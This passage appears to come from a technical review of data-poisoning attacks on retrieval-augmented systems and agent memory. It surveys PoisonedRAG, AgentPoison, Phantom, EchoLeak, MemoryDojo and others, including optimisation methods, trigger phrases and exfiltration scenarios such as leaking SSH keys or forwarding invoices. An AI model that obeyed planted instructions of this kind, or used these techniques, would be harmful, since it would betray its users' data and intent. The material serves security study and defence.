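The retrieval condition also held on HotpotQA, where the retriever fetched 99% of the false passages without extra help from the attacker. HotpotQA questions tend to name several people or things, and a passage written to answer one probably repeats most of the names.

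The gibberish in the second row comes from an earlier attack. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted passages that a retriever would fetch for almost any question, including questions the attacker had never seen. They grouped training questions by similarity and optimised one passage of 50 tokens for each group, swapping tokens to raise its average score:

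$$a=\underset{a'}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)^{\top}E_d(a')$$

where $Q$ is the group of questions. One such passage reached Contriever's top 20 for 84% of new questions from Natural Questions, and ten reached it for 98%. Fifty of these passages, moved into a corpus of financial documents, reached the top 20 for 94% of the questions there. Other retrievers held up better. Against one called DPR, 50 passages worked for only 19% of questions, although 500 worked for more than half.

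These rates measure how often the passages were retrieved. When Zou and colleagues measured success by the model's answer instead, the same kind of passage scored between 1% and 3%. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a conspiracy theory about chemtrails, and ten of those passages reached the top 20 for 60% of questions. That could spread a slogan among people who read search results, but it wouldn't make a model name the wrong chief executive.

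Their attack also requires white-box access to the retriever. Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, even a closely related one, and they never worked on BM25, an older method that matches keywords. PoisonedRAG's method of copying the question is cruder, but any retriever is likely to rank a copy highly.

### False facts and injected instructions

The instruction in the fourth row was to output the false answer when asked the target question. This worked 62% of the time on Natural Questions, against 97% for PoisonedRAG. But the retriever passed only about 73% of the instructions to the model, and PoisonedRAG had up to five passages supporting the same false answer, so the gap may not mean that models follow planted commands less readily than they repeat planted claims.

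The order reverses when attackers plant only one text per question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two attacks this way on newer models in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, an injected instruction succeeded 85% of the time and a black-box PoisonedRAG text 69%. Instructions succeeded more often on all three question sets and all four models tested.

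Attackers may prefer false facts to instructions because false facts are harder to catch. A filter for instructions misses them, and a filter for falsehoods would need the right answer, which is what the system was looking up.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with a language model acting as a detector. It caught 95% of the injected instructions and cut their success rate to 6%. But it caught only 10% of the false texts written for the researchers' own attack, CorruptRAG, while wrongly flagging 20% of the clean ones. CorruptRAG still succeeded at least 92% of the time. Another defence, which warns the model against instructions in the retrieved text, lowered the success rate of injected instructions from 78% to 63% and made practically no difference to CorruptRAG.

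So an attacker who only wants a wrong answer has good reason to plant a false fact, but getting the system to do something unrelated to the question, such as sending private data to a stranger, usually requires an instruction.

### From five texts to one

PoisonedRAG's five texts could fill all of the top five search results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts were relevant. Five planted texts easily outnumber those relevant texts, while a single planted text has to compete with legitimate texts and with what the model learned in training.

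To counter the correct answer, CorruptRAG follows a copy of the question with a claim that many outdated sources give that answer, but that the latest data support the false one. In a second version, a language model rewrites this claim in more natural prose.

In the original experiment, the attack could fail if a planted passage mentioned the correct answer. When GPT-3.5 was asked about the CH3COO⁻ ion, it received planted passages calling the ion sulfate, but one added that it was "typically known as the acetate ion", and GPT-3.5 gave the correct name. CorruptRAG deliberately mentions the correct answer so that the model already has a reason to treat accurate texts as outdated when it reads them.

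*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes another single-text attack, AuthChain, designed for questions that link several facts. One language model breaks the question into the things it names and the relations between them, and others revise the passage until it covers them all. The last step adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. Averaged across six models, AuthChain succeeded 78% of the time on Natural Questions, 82% on MS MARCO and 87% on HotpotQA.

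In the same paper, the researchers tested why the endorsement matters, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval. They gave GPT models a mix of correct and false documents, with and without an endorsement on the false ones. When half the documents were correct, plain false documents misled GPT-4o 18% of the time and endorsed ones 56%. When three-quarters were correct, the figures were 2.5% and 46%. GPT-4o was good at rejecting a bare claim that contradicted both its training and most of the evidence, but much worse when the same claim came with an official name and a date.

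*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a story. The planted text mentions the old answer, describes made-up events that overturned it, and lists authorities that accept the new one. Greg Wise played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*, but the planted text in the paper's example claims that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected a long-standing mistake and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

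These three studies also tested PoisonedRAG with one text per question, which gives a rough check on whether their numbers are comparable. The table shows the range across models on Natural Questions.

| Study | Models | PoisonedRAG, one text | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Four, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 52–69% | 85–97% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 44–67% | 74–81% |
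| Lu and colleagues | Four small open models | 30–46% | 86–91% |

Zou and colleagues' own figure for one planted text among five, 48%, falls in the middle of these results. The last column isn't a reliable ranking of the attacks, because the choice of model and set-up seems to matter about as much as the choice of attack. The simpler version of CorruptRAG scored 89% to 97% in its designers' tests, but 47% to 58% when Lu and colleagues ran it on their smaller models. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors and also finds that none is best everywhere. The most influential part of its own attack was the explicit denial of the correct answer.

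Another caveat is that Lu and colleagues didn't test ToxicRAG among millions of texts, though it may well work there. For Natural Questions, they indexed only the 115 to 127 clean passages that belonged to their target questions, then added 100 planted texts, so nearly half the corpus was poison. On MS MARCO, where they indexed 9,139 clean passages, a planted text reached the top five for only 66% of questions and the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. They also ran a HotpotQA test with up to 100,000 clean documents, in which ToxicRAG's success varied less than CorruptRAG's, but the full HotpotQA corpus has more than five million.

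Other attacks try to make the planted text less conspicuous. A PoisonedRAG text starts with a question, which few encyclopedia entries do. In *RefineRAG*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) instead generate a complete false passage and refine it word by word, using a retriever to guide the changes, rather than joining two parts. They report 90% success on Natural Questions, with fewer grammar errors and less repetition than the attacks they compared it with. Other attackers tie retrieval to a trigger phrase, so that the planted text is retrieved only when someone uses that phrase.

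In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the generation condition for single texts. Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer that Argentina, not France, won the 2018 World Cup. One planted text says that Argentina won at the 2016 Olympics. Another says that the 2016 Olympic winner also won the 2018 World Cup. Neither text says that Argentina won the World Cup, but a model that reads both can deduce it. So the generation condition, which Zou and colleagues called necessary, has to hold only for the planted texts together.

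This is meant to get past defences that examine texts one at a time. Against a filter that looks for texts drawing an abnormal amount of the model's attention, the split attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with at most 17% for earlier attacks. It takes more work, because the attacker has to query the language model to tune phrases that make the texts seem authoritative. The texts are also less innocuous than the World Cup example suggests, because the attacker puts the question at the top of each one to get it retrieved.

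Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found the larger ones more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at drawing inferences. GPT-4o, by contrast, resisted bare false claims. Better reasoning seems to help models reject such claims but also to make them more vulnerable to attacks that rely on that reasoning. There is no good reason to expect the problem to disappear on its own in newer models.

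### Real documents and real questions

Most of these experiments give the attacker two advantages that a real system might not. The planted text enters the corpus whole, as its own entry, and the user asks exactly the question the attacker prepared for.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, took both away. An outsider doesn't know where the system will cut a long document into passages, also called chunks. If the system cuts every $C$ tokens without overlap, and a planted text of $n$ tokens sits at a random place in a longer document, the chance that a cut lands inside it is

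$$\Pr(\text{cut})=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{n-1}{C}\Big)$$

The researchers found that chunks of 128 tokens worked best for their test system. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words there, or roughly 140 tokens, so chunking would split them. The endorsement could end up in one chunk and the false answer in another.

AuthChain was the best of the four earlier attacks in this setting, and with Llama 3 8B it succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40–50%. This is hard to reconcile with *One Shot Dominance*, which had reported almost no loss from rewording (for example, from 81% to 79% for GPT-4o on Natural Questions). Perhaps a text already in pieces has less in common with a reworded question, but nobody has tested this.

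There were hints of both problems in earlier results. Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on an agent that could search the corpus several times before answering. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 72% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 52% on MS MARCO. The agent writes its own search phrases, so a copy of the user's question is probably a worse match for them. In AuthChain's own tests, the success rate with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA dropped from 90% to 61% when three rounds of related conversation came before the target question.

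If the research had stopped there, an operator could take some comfort from it. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues went on to build an attack for these conditions. They trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write the planted texts. For each text $P$ that it produced, it received a reward with four parts:

$$R(P)=R_{\text{retrieval}}+R_{\text{generation}}+R_{\text{rewording}}+R_{\text{fluency}}$$

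The first two are Zou and colleagues' conditions, measured on stand-in retrievers and a stand-in language model that the attacker runs locally. The third measures whether the text still works for reworded versions of the question, and the fourth penalises text that is hard to predict. To deal with chunking, the researchers split each text at a random point during training, scored both pieces and kept the better score. The model learned to write texts in which either piece is enough, by stating the false answer several times in slightly different sentences.

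The texts average 31 words, so by the formula above a cut would split one only about 30% of the time, and a piece usually still works. Confundo succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions, compared with 54% for AuthChain, and rewording reduced its success by only 7%. Without the training for cuts and rewording, its success fell to about 60%. It also succeeded 86% to 92% of the time on language models not used in its training, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model dates from 2025, so these figures are a better guide than PaLM 2's, though they are still weak evidence about the best models now.

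The realism objection was right that standard document processing broke the earlier attacks, but that was no reason for comfort, because one research group fixed the attack with a very small model. An operator who had tested a system with PoisonedRAG would have got a falsely reassuring result.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues also suggest that website owners could use such texts against scrapers. An owner would hide them in the page's code, where visitors don't see them, to spoil the answers of any RAG system that uses the scraped content. On a test homepage for a fictitious academic, the hidden texts left only 2 of 40 questions answerable. If site owners adopt this method, RAG operators will have to deal with poisoned texts from people who don't intend to harm their readers.

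### Getting the text in: EchoLeak

All these researchers planted the texts in their own test corpora. Zou and colleagues argue that outsiders could plant texts in a real corpus, and they cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia. But that estimate is for snapshots, and a chatbot that reads the live site would stop retrieving the planted text as soon as a volunteer reverted the edit.

Outsiders can get text into a company's AI system by emailing its employees, even though they can't edit the company's files. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails, documents and chats. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject,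 it could retrieve the email along with confidential material, and the instructions could make it send some of that material to a server outside the company. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

EchoLeak shows that an outsider's text can enter a company's retrieval through an ordinary inbox without anyone inside approving it. The attack used an injected instruction, so it is not evidence that a false fact would have fooled Copilot. The attacker also didn't need to guess the employee's exact question. Aim Security's researchers pointed out that a long email could cover many subjects, and that once the system split it into chunks, one would probably be close to whatever the employee asked. The chunking that broke PoisonedRAG's texts would have helped this attack.

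## Poisoned examples that an agent copies: the AgentPoison experiment

PoisonedRAG changed a system's answers by planting false facts. Some agents also retrieve examples of how to act. An agent that copies a bad example can do damage directly, because the surrounding software carries out whatever action the model chooses.

EHRAgent, for instance, lets clinicians search electronic health records by asking in ordinary English. Its memory stores past requests, each paired with the code that handled it. When a new request arrives, the retriever finds the most similar stored requests, and the software puts those pairs into the model's context as examples. The model writes new code on the same pattern, and the software runs it. Because the examples show the model what to do, the operator doesn't need to train it for the job.

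Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new request closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. Agents copied mistakes as readily as good work. With no attacker involved, EHRAgent got 13% of its tasks right when it saved all of its past runs, including its own errors, compared with 39% when it saved only the correct ones.

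### Planted pairs and an optimised trigger

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted bad examples tied to a trigger. Their attacker can add a few entries to the agent's memory and has white-box access to the encoder, but changes no weights. Each planted entry pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with a response that leads to a harmful action, such as deleting a patient's data. In the paper's illustration, a self-driving agent drives off normally when a passenger asks to go to O'Hare airport, but brakes hard if the passenger adds "Drive smooth and be safe!"

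In the notation used for PoisonedRAG, the attacker wants the trigger $x$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbf{1}\Big[M\big(q\oplus x,\;R_k(q\oplus x,\,D\cup A(x))\big)=a^{*}\Big]$$

Here $q\oplus x$ is a request with the trigger $x$ inserted, $A(x)$ is the set of planted pairs and $a^{*}$ is the harmful action. The attacker also wants the agent to behave normally when $x$ is absent.

The attacker doesn't know what the rest of the request will be, so copying it into the planted text, as PoisonedRAG does, isn't possible. Chen and colleagues instead searched for a trigger that moves every request containing it into one small region of the vector space, far from ordinary requests. The planted pairs contain the same trigger, so they sit in that region too. Two formulas express this, and the attacker wants both to be as low as possible:

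$$L_{\text{uni}}(x)=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert \qquad L_{\text{cpt}}(x)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert$$

$Q$ is a sample of requests, and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that ordinary requests form. The uniqueness loss $L_{\text{uni}}$ falls as triggered requests move away from those centres. The compactness loss $L_{\text{cpt}}$ falls as they move closer to their own average, $\bar{E}(x)$. The full problem adds two limits:

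$$\min_x\; L_{\text{uni}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

$L_{\text{tar}}$ is minus the average probability that the model chooses the harmful action once it has the planted examples. $L_{\text{coh}}$ is the logarithm of the triggered request's perplexity, so it is high when the request reads oddly. The constant $\lambda$ balances the first two terms, and the $\eta$s set the limits.

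Made-up vectors like those in the library example show why this works. Suppose the memory holds two ordinary entries, at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and one planted entry. A good trigger puts the planted entry at (−0.6, −0.8). A poor trigger hardly changes the vectors, so the planted entry stays among the ordinary ones, at (0.28, 0.96). The table gives the cosine scores for a new request.

| New request | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0.6, 0.8) | Score with the planted entry |
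|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, at (0.8, 0.6); planted entry uses the good trigger | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| Good trigger, at (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.80 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| Poor trigger, at (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The retriever ranks the planted entry first when a request contains the good trigger and last when it doesn't. It also ranks the entry last when the request contains the poor trigger.

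To find a trigger, Chen and colleagues had a language model suggest phrases suited to the agent's task. They then swapped tokens one at a time, much as HotFlip does, favouring replacements that kept to the two limits. The resulting triggers were "Be safe and make a discipline" for the driving agent and "mitchell stadiums" for the health-records agent.

Much of the attack's retrieval success depends on the uniqueness term. Without it, retrieval success fell from 80% to 57% on the driving agent and from 66% to 26% on a question-answering agent. The benefit of the limit on $L_{\text{tar}}$ is less clear. Without the limit, end-to-end success fell from 59% to 46% on the question-answering agent but rose from 58% to 84% on the health-records agent.

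### What the 80% and the 63% measure

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents, each with two language models (GPT-3.5 and a version of LLaMA 3) and two kinds of retriever. The driving agent, Agent-Driver, has a memory of about 23,000 driving situations. The question-answering agent, ReAct, searches 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The third agent, EHRAgent, had a memory of 700 past cases. The researchers had enlarged it from four cases because almost any attack worked on a memory that small.

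AgentPoison measured success at three stages. Retrieval counted as a success only if every example the agent retrieved was a planted one. The second figure is the share of those successes in which the model then chose the harmful action. The end-to-end figure is the share of all trials that ended in an unsafe path for the car, a wrong or unhelpful answer, or a command to delete data. The table averages the four combinations for each agent.

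| Agent | Planted entries | All retrieved examples planted | Harmful action, given that | Bad outcome, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 20 (0.09%) | 81% | 80% | 58% |
| ReAct | 4 (0.04%) | 64% | 43% | 69% |
| EHRAgent | 2 (0.29%) | 98% | 55% | 62% |
| Average | | 81.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The often-quoted 80% is therefore the retrieval rate, and the end-to-end rate is about 63%. The confusion starts in the abstract, where Chen and colleagues give an "average attack success rate" of 80% without saying which stage it measures. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports both figures with their stages. Chen and colleagues also give a poisoning rate below 0.1% in their abstract, which is correct for two of the agents but not for EHRAgent.

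The 63% is also hard to interpret. Multiplying the first two averages gives about 48%, so many bad outcomes must have come about another way. Some probably came from trials in which only some of the retrieved examples were planted. But for ReAct, any wrong answer counted as a bad outcome, and with LLaMA 3 the agent answered only about half the questions correctly even without an attack. In one rival attack on this agent, all the retrieved examples were planted in only 1.2% of trials and the agent never took the target action, yet the attack scored 45% end to end.

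The driving results have a similar problem. With LLaMA 3, a rival trigger that succeeded at retrieval in only 12.5% of trials led to an unsafe path in 42.5%, compared with 54.7% for AgentPoison. In one EHRAgent test, the model chose deletion in 7.7% of the trials with successful retrieval, but the end-to-end rate for deleting data was 68.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions. So the planted examples changed the agents' behavior, but the 63% figure probably overstates how often they were the cause.

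Retrieval success also depends on how many examples the agent fetches. Xiong and colleagues had EHRAgent retrieve four, following its original design, and two planted entries can't fill four places. An attacker would need more entries to meet the same strict standard there, although one or two bad examples among four might be enough to do harm.

On requests without the trigger, accuracy fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average and 4 points in the worst case. The trigger still worked after some changes of wording, though less often. Rephrasing it reduced retrieval success on the driving agent from 80% to 66%, and inserting three random letters reduced it to 47%. When the researchers rephrased the whole request to EHRAgent, end-to-end success dropped to 17%, presumably because few rewrites keep a phrase like "mitchell stadiums" in a question about a patient.

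### A backdoor that an operator can delete

In the agent's behavior, this attack looks like a backdoor planted during training, such as the one planted with 250 documents. *BadAgent* (2024) planted a backdoor during training by fine-tuning agents on poisoned data, and it survived further fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

AgentPoison does not change the model's weights, so the trigger becomes a harmless phrase if the operator deletes the planted pairs. If the system keeps a log, the operator can also look up which examples the agent retrieved just before a harmful action, whereas no such record exists for a behaviour stored in weights.

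Reviewing the memory entry by entry might not find the poison. For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues took real situations from the training data in which stopping was correct and added the trigger to them. A reviewer who checked whether each stored action suited its situation would approve every one. The harm comes from the association between the trigger and stopping, which a reviewer can see only by comparing the planted entries with one another. Deleting the planted entries would also leave behind any triggered run that the agent has since saved as a new example.

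### Who puts the trigger in the request?

The attacker needs the trigger to appear in a request, and a clinician is unlikely to type "mitchell stadiums" by chance. An attacker who is also a user could type it, for example to make a shared agent do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. An attacker could also put the phrase in a template that other people copy. Both are possible, but relying on them narrows the threat a good deal. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues count optimised trigger tokens in the user's query among the idealised set-ups that don't show whether planted text would be retrieved in practice.

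Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, got round this by choosing a trigger that people already use, such as "iPhone", "Netflix" or "LeBron James". AgentPoison optimises the words in the request, while Phantom keeps the trigger word fixed and optimises the planted document $P$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{ret}}(P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[s(q_j,P)-s(q_j\oplus w,P)\Big]$$

where $w$ is the trigger word and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are unrelated questions without it. The loss is low when the document scores well against questions containing the word and badly against the same questions without it. The optimisation is necessary. When the researchers simply repeated the trigger word in the document, it never reached the top five. The rest of the document is an instruction, plus, for some models, a string of tokens optimised to make the model obey it.

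Chaudhari and colleagues planted one document among more than eight million passages and tested it with real user questions that already contained the trigger word. The retriever missed the document for 0% to 11% of questions, depending on the word. Four small open models followed an instruction to express hatred of a brand or person in 80% to 96% of answers, and never did so without the attack. Instructions to refuse to answer seemed to work about as well, but some models often refused even without the attack. Gemma 7B, for example, refused 57% of questions about Spotify without the attack and 67% with it. In another test, a planted instruction made Llama 3 8B email the retrieved text to an outside address 64% of the time.

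The attack worked with only about half of 198 candidate words, because a retriever responds strongly to some words and barely at all to others. Documents optimised for the retriever Contriever never reached the top five results of two other retrievers. The attack was also less effective on larger models, and GPT-4 followed the refusal instruction for only 11% to 25% of questions. Still, a document built with Contriever worked on Nvidia's ChatRTX, even though the researchers didn't know which retriever it used. When they asked about the Xbox, ChatRTX began its answers with "I hate Xbox".

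Phantom answers the objection well for retrieval, because it shows that a word victims use anyway can trigger a retrieval backdoor. But its documents contain commands rather than examples, so it doesn't show that an agent will copy a harmful example retrieved this way.

An attacker does not always need a trigger. Chang and colleagues found that unoptimised injected instructions were never retrieved for natural queries in any of 11 standard collections. They then searched for a short opening, ten tokens by default, to bring such a text close to one chosen query. This required only paid access to the encoder, at about 21 cents per query for OpenAI's. In one test, a user asked a group of agents to summarise emails on a common subject. A single poisoned email made GPT-4o send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in over 80% of trials.

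*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) is closer to AgentPoison in how it uses examples. The attacker plants records of supposedly successful past work, and the retriever returns them for similar ordinary tasks. But the paper's main measure is the share of retrieved records that are poisoned, which doesn't show how often the agent acted on the poisoned records.

### False technical advice: Poisoned Playbooks

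*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, June 2026) tested an attack that uses neither a trigger nor an instruction. It studied security agents, which look for weaknesses in software and test whether an intruder could exploit them. These agents rely on write-ups that strangers post on blogs and code-sharing sites, especially when a vulnerability is new and the software's maker has published little about it.

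The researchers wrote false write-ups that an attacker could post on such sites. A typical one described a solver's own attempts, with invented measurements, and explained why the correct approach supposedly fails. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write. Their agent searched a private collection of 8,651 write-ups, and they planted one false write-up per task. The tasks were 11 hacking puzzles and 11 real vulnerabilities. The models included Claude Opus 4 and 4.6, and the researchers ran some tests on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All the models were much newer than those in AgentPoison.

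Park and colleagues counted the poison as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the false write-up. Some agents then dismissed a real vulnerability. Others pursued a weakness that didn't exist, or kept to the right idea but used a method that couldn't work. These are the results for Opus 4.6 on the real vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerabilities | What the model could check the claim against | Adopted |
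|---|---|---|
| Three well-known ones, including Log4Shell | Plenty of information from its training | 0 of 3 |
| One recent flaw in the database Redis | Detailed knowledge of how Redis works | 0 of 1 |
| Seven other recent ones | Nothing available during the task | 7 of 7 |

In the question-answering tests, the attack's success depended heavily on how many planted texts the retriever fetched. Here, the agent often retrieved the false write-up and then rejected it. On one puzzle, models adopted a false claim about a database when the researchers gave them the write-up. In the full system, the agent retrieved the same write-up but rejected the claim after also finding code that contradicted it. On another puzzle, the agent adopted a false claim about an outside component whose code it couldn't see.

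Park and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the agent has evidence against the claim. They sort claims into three levels:

$$\text{level}(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the files at hand settle } c\\ 2 & \text{if they don't, but the model's own knowledge can}\\ 3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Agents rejected claims at level 1 and adopted them at level 3. At level 2 the result depended on the model. A claim can move from level 3 to level 2 when a model knows more, as with the false claim about Redis, which an earlier model had adopted. A claim about software released after the model's training can't move this way unless the model checks the claim. None of the agents tried to check, for example by finding out the exact version of a component or testing it.

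The conclusion is plausible, but these results don't test it independently. Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly according to whether the agent had adopted the claim, so some of the match between level and adoption comes from how they assigned the levels. They also removed correct write-ups from the collection where necessary, so that none contradicted the false one. That is realistic in the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, but less so a year later.

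Why an agent rejects a claim matters for defence. On five puzzles where the agent had always adopted the false claim, the researchers told it to separate what it could verify from what it couldn't. Adoption fell to about zero because the agent went back to the source code it had been given. Without source code or other evidence to check, the same instruction can make an agent more cautious but can't supply the right answer.

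## One poisoned tool result that an agent remembers: the MemoryDojo experiment

In AgentPoison, the researchers wrote the bad examples into the agent's memory themselves. Outsiders rarely have that access, but they may not need it, because many agents write their own memories from what they read. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting one text in one tool result and letting the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. With texts optimised for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

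### Reading, acting and writing

A session here is one task, from the user's request to the agent's final reply, and each session starts with a fresh context. Before session $t$, the memory system searches for entries that bear on the new request $x_t$:

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},\,x_t)$$

$M_{t-1}$ is the memory as the previous session left it, $\rho$ is the system's search method, and $c_t$ is the text it returns, which goes into the context along with the request. The agent then works on the task, calling tools and reading their results. When it has finished, the memory system updates its store:

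$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\,\tau_t)$$

The record of the session, $\tau_t$, contains the request, the tool calls, their results and the reply. $U$ stands for whatever the system does with that record, such as saving it whole, extracting facts from it or merging it with older entries.

The attacker controls part of one tool result. If the real result is $o$ and the planted text is $p$, the agent receives their concatenation, $o\parallel p$. This combined result is part of $\tau_t$, so $U$ processes $p$ along with the rest of $\tau_t$, and $\rho$ may return $p$ in any later session.

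Yang and colleagues give the example of an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might obey and leak one invoice, but its next session would start without the email. An agent with memory may save a note that the user wants this. The next time the user asks it to send an invoice, $\rho$ returns the note because it is about invoices, and the agent forwards that invoice too, even though the email is no longer in the context. The note records a stranger's instruction as the user's own preference, and its wording may not show where it came from.

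### One planted text in 155 sequences of tasks

The researchers took their tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulations in which an agent does office work, plans travel, handles banking or uses the messaging service Slack. They joined compatible tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. In 93 of these, every task came from a single field. Another 31 mixed all four fields, and the last 31 repeated the mixed sequences, each with about 50 harmless conversations already in the agent's memory.

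The MemoryDojo experiment ran its sequences with five open-source memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. The main model was GPT-5.6-Luna. Except in tests of timing, the planted text went into a tool result in the first session. The attacker wanted the agent to send a specified email to a stranger in the office work tasks, transfer \$10 to a stranger's account in the banking tasks, and recommend a particular hotel in the travel tasks.

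MemoryDojo has separate measures for each stage of the attack. The storage rate is the share of runs in which the memory contains the planted text after that session, whether word for word, reworded or in fragments. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns at least one such entry. Two more measures cover what the agent does. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in session $t$ of run $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

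$$\text{BR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{t>t_0}z_{j,t}\ge 1\Big] \qquad \text{BRT}=\frac{\sum_j\sum_{t>t_0}z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j-t_0)}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $t_0$ is the session with the planted text and $T_j$ is the last session of run $j$. BR, short for behavioral reach, is the share of runs in which the attack works at least once later on. BRT is the share of later tasks in which it works. Suppose there are two runs with ten later tasks each, and the agent sends the attacker's email five times in one run and never in the other. BR is 50% and BRT is 25%. Both leave out session $t_0$ itself, so they count only effects that came through memory.

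These are the results for plain, unoptimised texts in the 93 sequences that stayed in one field:

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected (BRT) | Runs affected (BR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Four of the five systems stored the planted text almost every time, so measuring storage alone would have made those four look equally vulnerable. Even when the text was retrieved into the context, the agent acted on it in only 14% of tasks with Mem0 and about a quarter with the other four systems.

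In the stronger attack, a second language model rewrote the planted text over several rounds. It had a description of the memory system and a separate set of practice tasks, but no access to the test tasks. After each round, it received a report on whether the text had failed at storage, at retrieval or in the agent's response.

The rewritten texts were often less effective in the session where the agent first read them. With Mem0, the agent obeyed immediately in 10% of runs, compared with 21% for the plain texts, but the share of runs affected later rose from 15% to 40%. Ordinary prompt injection tests stop at the end of the first session, so the rewritten texts would have scored as weaker despite being more dangerous.

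The next table shows the share of runs affected later under different conditions.

| Memory system | One field, plain text | One field, optimised | One field, optimised, planted halfway | Mixed fields | Mixed fields after about 50 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 52% | 47% | 31% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 47% | 60% | 45% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 11% | 25% | 13% |
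| Letta | 17% | 51% | 12% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 39% | 32% | 22% |

After a history of harmless conversations, the results ranged from 0% to 45%. The fair comparison is with the mixed sequences without that history (25% to 60%), because mixing the fields also changes the results.

The share of runs affected also depends on how many chances the agent has to go wrong. A text planted halfway through a run has fewer later tasks to affect, which explains some of the drop in that column. With Mem0, the share of later tasks affected rose from 21% to 25% when the text came halfway. A low rate per task can also add up over a long run, which matters if the attacker needs to succeed only once, as with a single bank transfer. After the harmless history, Memora's agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

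### Why the five systems differ

Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session and saves only those. That step lost the planted text in 39% of runs. The extraction isn't designed as a security check, though, and the optimised texts got through it 77% of the time. Once Mem0 had saved a text, it usually returned it later.

A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original wording, and it searches whole notes. If one part of a note matches a request, the search also returns any planted text in that note. Memora extracts facts but also keeps the sessions they came from, and its search can follow a link from a fact back to its session. In one run that the researchers traced, the direct search results included a harmless fact but not the poisoned session, and the link from that fact brought the planted text into the context.

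Graphiti also keeps the original sessions, but it builds a network of people, things and relations from them, and its search returns only the relations. In one banking run, the store contained the planted text word for word, but the search results for a later request did not include it. This explains how Graphiti can store the text 98% of the time and return it in only a third of later tasks. An operator who searched the store for poison would therefore find many planted texts that the agent never received.

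Letta has a core memory, a small block of text that goes into the context of every session, whatever the request. It also has an archive and a conversation history, which it searches. A background process selects what to move into the core. With plain texts, there was a later effect in 17% of Letta's runs and 15% of its tasks. These similar figures suggest that a run was affected either nearly all the time or not at all. Graphiti had more affected runs than Letta but fewer affected tasks, so which system looks safer depends on the measure.

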